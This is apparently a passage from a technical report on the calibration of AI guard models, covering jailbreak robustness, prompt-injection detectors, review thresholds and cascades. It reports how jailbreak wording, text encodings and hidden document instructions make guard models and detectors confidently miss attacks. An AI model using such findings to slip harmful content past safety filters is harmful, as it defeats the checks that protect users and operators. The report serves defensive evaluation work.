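On PolicyGuardBench, the model's F1 was 66.8 without calibration and 64.7 with temperature scaling. These scores should have been the same, because temperature scaling can't change labels at the 50% threshold. The rows may come from separately trained models, in which case some of the differences in ECE may be due to training rather than the calibration method. The gap between temperature scaling and the calibration loss is probably too large for this to explain, but the gap between Thermometer and the loss may be small enough.

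The researchers also tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on one dataset works on others. They set the threshold on their own validation data so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases by itself and pass the rest to a human or a larger model. On the three new benchmarks, the model decided only 34% to 42% of cases when trained without the calibration loss, compared with 73% to 78% when trained with it.

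The uncalibrated version had higher F1 scores on the cases it kept (80 to 88, compared with 67 to 82) because it kept only the easiest ones. An operator who had planned to send a fifth of the traffic to reviewers would have had to send about three fifths. *UniGuard* doesn't report the same test with temperature scaling or Thermometer.

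## Does recalibration hold up under jailbreak attacks?

Recalibration does little for guard models under jailbreak attacks. In the most direct test, six models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 50.8 points on jailbreak prompts, and the best of three post-hoc methods, contextual calibration, only lowered it to 43.9. It made most of the models more likely to flag any message, which usually made their probabilities worse on ordinary messages. No correction based on the score alone can avoid this trade-off, because attacks change how often a message with a given score is harmful.

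### Jailbreak prompts from HarmBench

Liu and colleagues ran this test on HarmBench-adv, a set of 602 jailbreak prompts from several kinds of attack, with chatbots' responses to them. They did not fit any correction to attacked data. The temperatures came from XSTest, the contextual constants came from a blank message, and batch calibration used the whole attacked set as its batch. The table gives ECE in points. Its second column shows the same models on HarmBench's plain requests, but the comparison is approximate because those are different requests.

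| Guard model (2023–2024) | Plain requests, uncorrected | Jailbreaks, uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
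| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 38.6 |
| Average | 37.2 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |

The averages in the last row were recalculated for this report because the published ones don't match their columns. Liu and colleagues report 54.0, 52.1, 43.3 and 57.3 for the four jailbreak columns. The first, second and fourth are averages over only five models, leaving out WildGuard. The 43.3 for contextual calibration matches neither the five-model average (47.4) nor the six-model average (43.9). The published averages therefore suggest a gain of 10.7 points from contextual calibration, but the gain over all six models is 6.9. More than half of that 6.9 comes from Llama Guard 2.

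Even with the best method for each model, ECE stayed between 35 and 59 points for the five models other than WildGuard. Aegis-Guard Defensive did best with no correction.

HarmBench's requests are all harmful, so the ECE here mostly reflects attacks that a model confidently labelled safe.

Liu and colleagues use WildGuard, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points, as an example of a guard model that classifies attacks well but is badly calibrated. The example is weak evidence because the two figures are hard to reconcile and may come from different set-ups. If all 602 prompts count as harmful, an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard missed about 13% of them. Contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199, so every attack it had already flagged would end up with an unsafe probability of at least 99.5%, and the ECE after calibration could be at most about 14 points. The published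 value is 26.2. The ECEs would better fit a model that confidently missed about a third of the attacks, but its F1 would then be about 79%.

### Why temperature scaling barely helps

Temperature scaling cut the ECE of each of Hu's chat models by more than half on familiar data, but it reduced the average ECE by less than 2 points on the jailbreak prompts.

Suppose a guard model flags 50 of 100 attacks and misses the other 50, always with 99% confidence. Its ECE is 49 points. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers every confidence to 91% and the ECE to 41 points. A much higher temperature could bring the ECE close to zero, but only by moving every probability to about 50%, and the 50 missed attacks would still be labelled safe. If the model missed more than half of the attacks, even a very high temperature could not bring the ECE to zero, because confidence in the predicted label cannot fall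 below 50%.

### Why contextual calibration gains, and what it costs

Guard models tend to misclassify successful jailbreak prompts as safe with high confidence. Contextual calibration happens to shift most of these models toward "unsafe". Five of the six rate a blank message as more likely safe than unsafe, so the method adds a positive constant to their log-odds of "unsafe". All five improved on the jailbreak prompts. Aegis-Guard Defensive, the only model with a negative constant, got worse by 14 points.

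Recalibration multiplies Llama Guard 2's odds of "unsafe" by 90. This raises an attack with an unsafe probability of 2% to 65%, so the model now flags it, but an attack at 0.1% rises only to 8%, which is too low to be flagged. The model's remaining ECE of 35 points probably comes from attacks like the second one.

Contextual calibration doesn't distinguish attacks from ordinary messages, so it lowers the threshold for both, which makes results worse for ordinary users. It raised WildGuard's ECE by 19.2 points on ToxicChat's real user prompts and lowered it by 8.7 points on the jailbreak prompts. If the ECE of mixed traffic were simply a weighted average of the two, attacks would have to make up about 69% of WildGuard's traffic before the correction reduced overall ECE. The same rough calculation gives 22% for Llama Guard 2. The original Llama Guard is an exception, because its ECE fell on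 both sets.

Batch calibration made five of the six models worse. It assumes that about half of the batch is harmful, but here the whole batch was harmful.

### Responses to jailbreak prompts

Guard models were much better calibrated on the chatbots' responses than on the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues tested nearly the same responses twice, once paired with the plain request and once with the jailbreak prompt, so the first two columns of numbers below show the effect of the attack wording fairly directly. Values are ECE in points.

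| Guard model | With plain request, uncorrected | With jailbreak prompt, uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.2 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 13.7 | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 8.8 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 26.1 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 18.0 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
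| HarmBench (Llama) | 15.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 13.1 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 29.1 | 18.7 |
| MD-Judge | 17.7 | 12.9 | 17.2 | 32.9 | 12.9 |
| WildGuard | 12.8 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.8 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

On average, the attack wording made almost no difference, although it worsened results for both HarmBench classifiers and the original Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change prompts more than responses. A harmful answer probably looks much the same whether the user asked for it directly or through a jailbreak.

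The temperature scaling column averages 18.1, level with batch calibration at 17.9. The published average is 17.1, which would make temperature scaling the best method. Only Llama Guard 2 and 3 account for its gain, and the other seven models got slightly worse on average.

Even those two gains shrink when the responses are grouped by the chatbot that wrote them. Liu and colleagues made ten such groups of 33 to 69 responses. Temperature scaling cut Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8 points to 8.8 on the pooled responses, but the average ECE across the ten groups fell only from 27.8 to 25.8. Chance alone could produce an ECE of around 10 points in groups this small. The rest of the gap between the pooled and grouped results is probably because the model is overconfident on some chatbots' responses and underconfident on others', and these errors cancel in the pool. Operators usually protect a single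 chatbot, so the pooled figure may be too optimistic for them.

### One score cannot serve two kinds of traffic

Suppose that 2% of messages with a log-odds score of −3 are harmful in ordinary traffic, but 60% are harmful during an attack because attackers have found wordings that score low. Any recalibration function, whether a temperature, a Platt fit or a set of isotonic steps, assigns a single probability to a score of −3, so it cannot match both rates.

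| Probability assigned to a score of −3 | Error in ordinary traffic (points) | Error under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 58 |
| 31% | 29 | 29 |
| 60% | 58 | 0 |

If attackers sent a tenth of the messages with this score, the right average would be 7.8%, and a function fitted to that mixture would be calibrated overall. Its estimate would still be far too low for the attackers' messages and somewhat too high for everyone else's. The function would also stop being calibrated overall once attackers sent more or fewer messages.

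The label-shift correction from the previous section doesn't solve this, because it assumes that harmful messages score as they did before, and attackers try to change those scores. The operator needs information beyond the score, such as a separate sign that a message is an attack, or the chatbot's response.

Another possible repair is to reweight the fitting examples to resemble the new traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models used as judges, notes that this works when the same input has the same chance of each label in both settings and the fitting data covers the kinds of input that appear in use. Jailbreaks may well meet the first condition, since a harmful request stays harmful, but new attacks almost by definition fail the second because the fitting data doesn't cover them.

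Adding known jailbreaks to the fitting data may not be enough either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 91% of the public prompts and 34% of the new ones. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen some of them in training.

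This result is about accuracy, but it limits what recalibration can do. An average confidence of 91% would match the model's accuracy on the public prompts but would be 57 points above its 34% accuracy on the new ones. Temperature scaling can't lower a binary classifier's confidence in its predicted label below 50%, so the ECE on the new prompts would be at least 16 points at any temperature. The new set is small, though, and the other guard models lost less accuracy.

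### When attacks change the ranking

Moving the threshold can help if a classifier's scores still rank harmful messages above benign ones, but Luo and colleagues found that jailbreak attacks can damage the ranking too. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in a plain version and a version with jailbreak wording. The jailbreak wording raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the AUROC of their classifier, which reads the chat model's internal attention patterns to separate harmful requests from benign ones, from 0.936 to 0.803.

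Among the 100 harmful requests with jailbreak wording, the classifier usually scored the 27 successful attacks below the 73 failed ones. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, where 0.5 is chance. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than benign ones (AUROC 0.803), so successful attacks did not generally score below benign requests.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, a filter stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, so 23 of the 27 successful attacks got through. The filter still prevented some harm, but most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

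An increasing function can't fix this, because it keeps the successful attacks ranked below the failed ones. A decreasing function would raise the 0.220 to 0.780, but it would also lower the 0.803 to 0.197, ranking most benign requests above harmful ones.

Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features of the chat model to predict which attacks would succeed. It reached an AUROC of 0.930, or 0.883 when a different model judged the outcomes, so the features contained the information needed to predict success. This isn't recalibration, because it requires new training and labels for a different question.

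These scores come from inside a chat model, and a guard model may behave differently. Luo and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on the same prompts. With the jailbreak wording, its AUROC for harmful versus benign requests fell only from 0.875 to 0.840, so its ranking mostly survived. Its AUROC for predicting whether an attack would succeed was 0.507, about chance, so an operator could not have used even a perfectly calibrated probability that a prompt is harmful to identify which attacks would work.

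An attack can also completely remove a classifier's ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. When Luo and colleagues applied simple text encodings to both harmful and benign prompts, their classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.5, the level of chance. Platt scaling fitted on ordinary prompts still left an ECE of 24 to 40 points. With such scores, the best any correction could do is give every prompt the same probability.

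### Lost rankings and misplaced thresholds

A new threshold is enough against attacks that only shift a classifier's scores, but attacks that damage its ranking require a better classifier. *Confidently Wrong* gives examples of both from three prompt-injection detectors, each with a fixed threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts. The detectors missed 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreak prompts sent directly, which resemble their training data. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions that were hidden in documents and redirected an AI application without containing anything harmful.

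Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of benign documents of the same kind raised all three detectors' miss rates to between 96% and 100%, because the old threshold had flagged far more than 1% of those documents. The detectors' AUROCs on these attacks were between 0.42 and 0.63, so no threshold could work well.

A general chat model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, did much better when asked whether each input contained an injection, with an AUROC of 0.909 on the same hidden instructions. At its fixed threshold it still missed 80.5% of them, but it flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. A new threshold, or an intercept fitted on similar documents, would probably help. An operator needs labelled attacks and benign messages of the relevant kind to tell whether recalibration would help a given classifier.

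### What newer tests measure

No newer test seems to repeat Liu and colleagues' comparison of post-hoc methods on jailbreak prompts. The closest is the previous section's test of a Platt fit on WildJailbreak, but it used a classifier of internal features, not a guard model.

Some recent work uses training to improve calibration, but tests calibration and resistance to attacks separately. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to predict, from the first few tokens of a chatbot's response, how likely the finished response is to be unsafe. For each training example, they sampled 16 continuations and used the share that a judge model called unsafe as the target. The average ECE across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset was 72% lower than that of the best existing method, measured against the judge model's verdicts. For six jailbreak attacks, they report that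 at most 1% succeeded, which does not show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model harder to attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that general language models state in words. One calibration method made the models less overconfident, but attacks then changed their answers and confidence more than they did without it.

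An ordinary ECE on mostly benign traffic would not reveal these failures. *Confidently Wrong* proves that m confidently missed attacks among N messages add at most m/N to the ECE, so ten missed attacks in 10,000 messages add at most 0.1 percentage points. Lek and colleagues also report the share of items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. But rare attacks also have little effect on this share, unless the operator computes it on the attacks alone.

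## What does a recalibrated score change in use?

A recalibrated score changes decisions only when someone uses it as a probability. Operators do this when they calculate a threshold from how harmful each kind of error is, compare scores from different guard models, or send every verdict below a fixed confidence to a reviewer or a larger model. If an operator instead tunes the threshold on labelled examples from their own traffic, the raw and temperature-scaled scores give the same verdicts.

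### Thresholds calculated from costs

Missing a harmful message and flagging a harmless one rarely cost the same. If a message has an unsafe probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p) · c_false alarm on average, and letting it through costs p · c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + c_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so the operator should flag some messages that are probably harmless.

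The rule works only if p is accurate. The table shows four messages scored by a guard model that needs a temperature of 3. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Raw unsafe probability | Corrected (T = 3) | Cost of flagging | Cost of letting through | 10% rule on raw score | 10% rule on corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.66 | let through | let through |
| 1% | 18% | 0.82 | 1.60 | let through | flag |
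| 5% | 27% | 0.73 | 2.45 | let through | flag |
| 20% | 39% | 0.61 | 3.48 | flag | flag |

With raw scores, the rule lets through every message scored between 0.14% and 10%, although about a third of those near 10% are harmful.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the rule will work, because most scores may be far from the threshold. An operator should check how often messages scored near 10% turn out to be harmful.

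The probability also has to reflect the share of harmful messages in the operator's traffic. If a guard model is calibrated on balanced data but 1% of real messages are harmful, the label-shift correction shows that a 10% threshold on real traffic corresponds to a 92% threshold on the model's scores.

Hu used costs to choose between models rather than to set thresholds. The average cost per message, again in units of one false alarm, is

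R = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · miss rate

where π is the harmful share of the traffic and λ is the cost of a miss. Hu compared models for harmful shares from 1% to 50% and values of λ of 1, 5 and 10, using each model's own labels. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, was the cheapest in five of the 15 cases, all with a harmful share of 10% or less. Qwen2.5-32B was the cheapest in nine, and Gemma-2-9B only when half the messages were harmful and a miss cost ten times as much.

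In all five cases where OLMo-2-7B won, flagging nothing would have cost even less. With 1% harmful messages and λ = 10, for example, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.15 per message and flagging nothing costs 0.10. The models' labels amount to a 50% threshold on scores that don't account for how rare harmful messages are. With probabilities calibrated for this traffic, the cost rule flags a message only when flagging it lowers the expected cost, so on average it can't do worse than flagging nothing.

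### Thresholds tuned on labelled traffic

An operator with labelled examples can skip the formula by trying every threshold on the raw score and keeping the one with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms. Apart from sampling noise, this search would choose a threshold near 0.14% for the guard model in the table above and flag the same messages as a 10% threshold on the corrected score. Any strictly increasing correction leaves the trade-off between misses and false alarms unchanged.

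Recalibration still has some advantages here. If the operator decides that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms instead of nine, they can move the threshold from 10% to 5% without another search. Calibrated probabilities also let the operator estimate how much harmful content gets through. If 100,000 unflagged messages have an average unsafe probability of 0.4%, about 400 of them are harmful. With few labelled examples, a fitted correction may also give a more stable threshold than a search, which depends heavily on a handful of examples near the cutoff.

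Neither approach helps much with a reasoning guard whose scores are nearly all zero or one.

### Scores from several guard models

Tuning a separate threshold for each guard model doesn't make the models' scores comparable. In Hu's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 8.1 and OLMo-2-7B needed 2.7. A raw unsafe probability of 99% becomes 64% for the first model and 85% for the second, and a raw 95% from OLMo-2-7B becomes 75%. If an operator puts both models' flags into one queue for reviewers, sorting by raw score places Qwen's 99% ahead of OLMo's 95%, and sorting by corrected score reverses them, even though each correction preserves the order of its own model's flags.

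Averaging two models' scores also assumes that they share a scale. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested systems for recognising high-stakes conversations, in which a small classifier reads a chat model's internal activations and passes some inputs to a larger model. In one example, a report on a wrist scan, the small classifier correctly gave a 5% probability of high stakes and the larger model wrongly gave nearly 100%. The average is about 53%, so the larger model's overconfident score determines the label.

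The same problem can arise with one model and several kinds of text. When Hu ranked all items from the seven datasets together and removed the least confident half, OLMo-2-7B was wrong on 24.7% of the rest. Ranking within each dataset lowered this to 19.3%, probably because the model is confidently wrong on BeaverTails, so too few of those items reached the reviewer under the combined ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, ranking within each dataset raised the error rate from 8.4% to 9.7%. A separate correction for each kind of text might combine the benefits of both rankings, but it needs labelled examples of each kind.

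### Sending uncertain messages to a reviewer

Human reviewers can check only part of the traffic, so many operators send them the least confident verdicts. Hu tested this approach by assuming that people review the least confident half of the items and measuring the model's error rate on the other half. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, gives the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed half, which would be 50% if that half were chosen at random.

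| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident 80% | Error rate, most confident half | Errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |

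Temperature scaling left every label and the order of the items unchanged, so review caught the same errors before and after it. Llama-3.1-8B was still wrong on 33% of the half of the items it was most confident about.

Calibration is also a poor guide to which model benefits most from review. After scaling, OLMo-2-7B had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen2.5-7B, but review caught 62% of its errors, compared with 80% of Qwen's.

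Adding an intercept can change which items go to review, because it shifts every log-odds score and confidence depends on a score's distance from zero. If two messages score −1 and 2, the classifier is less certain about the first. An intercept of −1.5 changes the scores to −2.5 and 0.5, which makes it less certain about the second. So Platt scaling preserves the order of the unsafe probabilities but not necessarily the order of the confidences. This could help a model that flags too much, such as Llama-3.1-8B, because reviewers would see more of its doubtful flags with a negative intercept.

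Temperature scaling matters if the operator reviews every message below a fixed confidence, such as 90%. It lowers the confidence of an overconfident model, so more messages fall below the cutoff and need review.

### Will a second opinion help?

A calibrated confidence estimates how likely a verdict is to be wrong, but not whether a larger model would get it right. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 20 times as much as a call to the larger model. The call is worthwhile only if the larger model is at least 5 percentage points more accurate on that kind of message. If both models are right 60% of the time on a group of messages, sending them to the larger model wastes money however well calibrated the smaller model is.

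Pona and colleagues trained a second small classifier to predict how much each input would gain from being sent to the larger model, defined as the probability that the larger model labels it correctly minus the probability that the first classifier does. When the system could send up to 35% of inputs to a much stronger model, this method was 2.8 points more accurate than sending the least certain ones. It also caught some confident mistakes. In one example, a chatbot explained how to damage a car's tires, and the first classifier confidently rated the conversation low-stakes. Ranking by uncertainty put the conversation 100th out of 128, too low to be sent to the larger model, which would have classified it correctly.

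Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found that calibration can matter little for such decisions. They studied AI agents doing chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, rather than content moderation. At points during a task, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planner, or quit. The researchers ran all three options from the same point and measured regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best one. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for steps and handoffs.

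They recalibrated two scores, the agent's stated confidence and a trained prediction of failure, and chose new thresholds on validation data after each correction.

| Score | Correction | ECE (points) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 46.3 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | Platt scaling | 0.6 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | Isotonic regression | 2.2 | 0.318 |
| Predicted failure | None | 6.0 | 0.358 |
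| Predicted failure | Platt scaling | 4.7 | 0.358 |
| Predicted failure | Isotonic regression | 9.7 | 0.462 |

Platt scaling removed almost all the calibration error in the stated confidence but did not reduce regret. Isotonic regression made decisions based on the failure score worse because it created ties.

Situations with similar failure scores often called for different actions. Among those with a predicted failure probability above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups were interleaved along the score, so no increasing correction can separate them. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same kind of predictor on the value of handing over, regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094 in a separate comparison.

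The argument about increasing corrections applies to guard models too, but Zhang and colleagues exempt rules that use probabilities and costs directly, like the 10% rule above. The size of the loss may be different for guard models. A human reviewer probably corrects most of a guard model's mistakes, so a likely mistake is usually worth reviewing, but a larger guard model trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes as the smaller one.

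### How much does a cascade need recalibration?

A cascade runs a small guard model on every message and sends uncertain ones to a larger model. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard model to an 8-billion-parameter one cost 55% less than running the larger model on every message, with accuracy within one percentage point. If the small model costs a quarter as much to run, the cascade must have sent about 20% of messages to the larger one.

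That saving doesn't show how much recalibration contributed. If the researchers tuned the cutoff on labelled examples from the same benchmarks, a temperature-scaled score would pass on the same 20% as the raw score, so scaling would have added nothing. Recalibration would matter if they fixed the cutoff in advance, for example by accepting every verdict with at least 90% confidence. Without it, an overconfident small model would keep too many of its mistakes. Platt scaling or isotonic regression could also have changed which verdicts counted as uncertain.

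*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration in a cascade with a fixed cutoff. The small model, Llama Guard 3 1B, passed a message to a larger model if the entropy of its verdict exceeded 0.5 bits, which means its confidence was below about 89%. A handover counted as correct only if the small model was wrong and the larger one right. The table gives the average F1 of these handovers over six datasets, along with the F1 of a learned router that uses the small model's internal features to predict which messages to pass on.

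| Method | Larger model: Llama Guard 3 8B | Larger model: Granite Guardian 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Batch calibration | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Learned router | 0.50 | 0.53 |

All three corrections led to worse decisions, on average, about which items to pass on, and temperature scaling had the worst effect. Its fitted temperature was presumably above 1, so it pushed many correct verdicts below the 89% cutoff. On the WildGuardMix test set, only 5% of items were worth passing on to Llama Guard 3 8B. The temperature-scaled score reached an F1 of 0.10 there, about the same as passing on every item would give.

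This doesn't mean scaling made the probabilities worse. The 0.5-bit cutoff was arbitrary for both scores, and Lee and colleagues did not retune it after scaling. With a new cutoff, the scaled score could have matched the raw one exactly. Extra handovers can also improve the final verdicts, though at a higher cost. This F1 counts each handover as an error unless it fixes a mistake.

The learned router did much better because it was trained to predict which mistakes the larger model would fix. Lee and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated small model can't predict this. But on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the larger model, the raw score did better than the router, reaching 0.42 against 0.35.

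Work on routing outside moderation also suggests that recalibration matters less than ranking. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies a classifier that decides which inputs a cheap model can handle in place of an expensive one. The paper recommends recalibration, but its guarantees hold without it. It finds that how well the classifier ranks inputs is the main limit on how many the cheap model can take.

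Recalibration is most useful in a cascade when the operator can't tune the cutoff on their own traffic. But an operator without labelled traffic also has to fit the correction on other data, which makes it unreliable. With a few hundred labelled messages from their own traffic, the operator could tune the cutoff directly.
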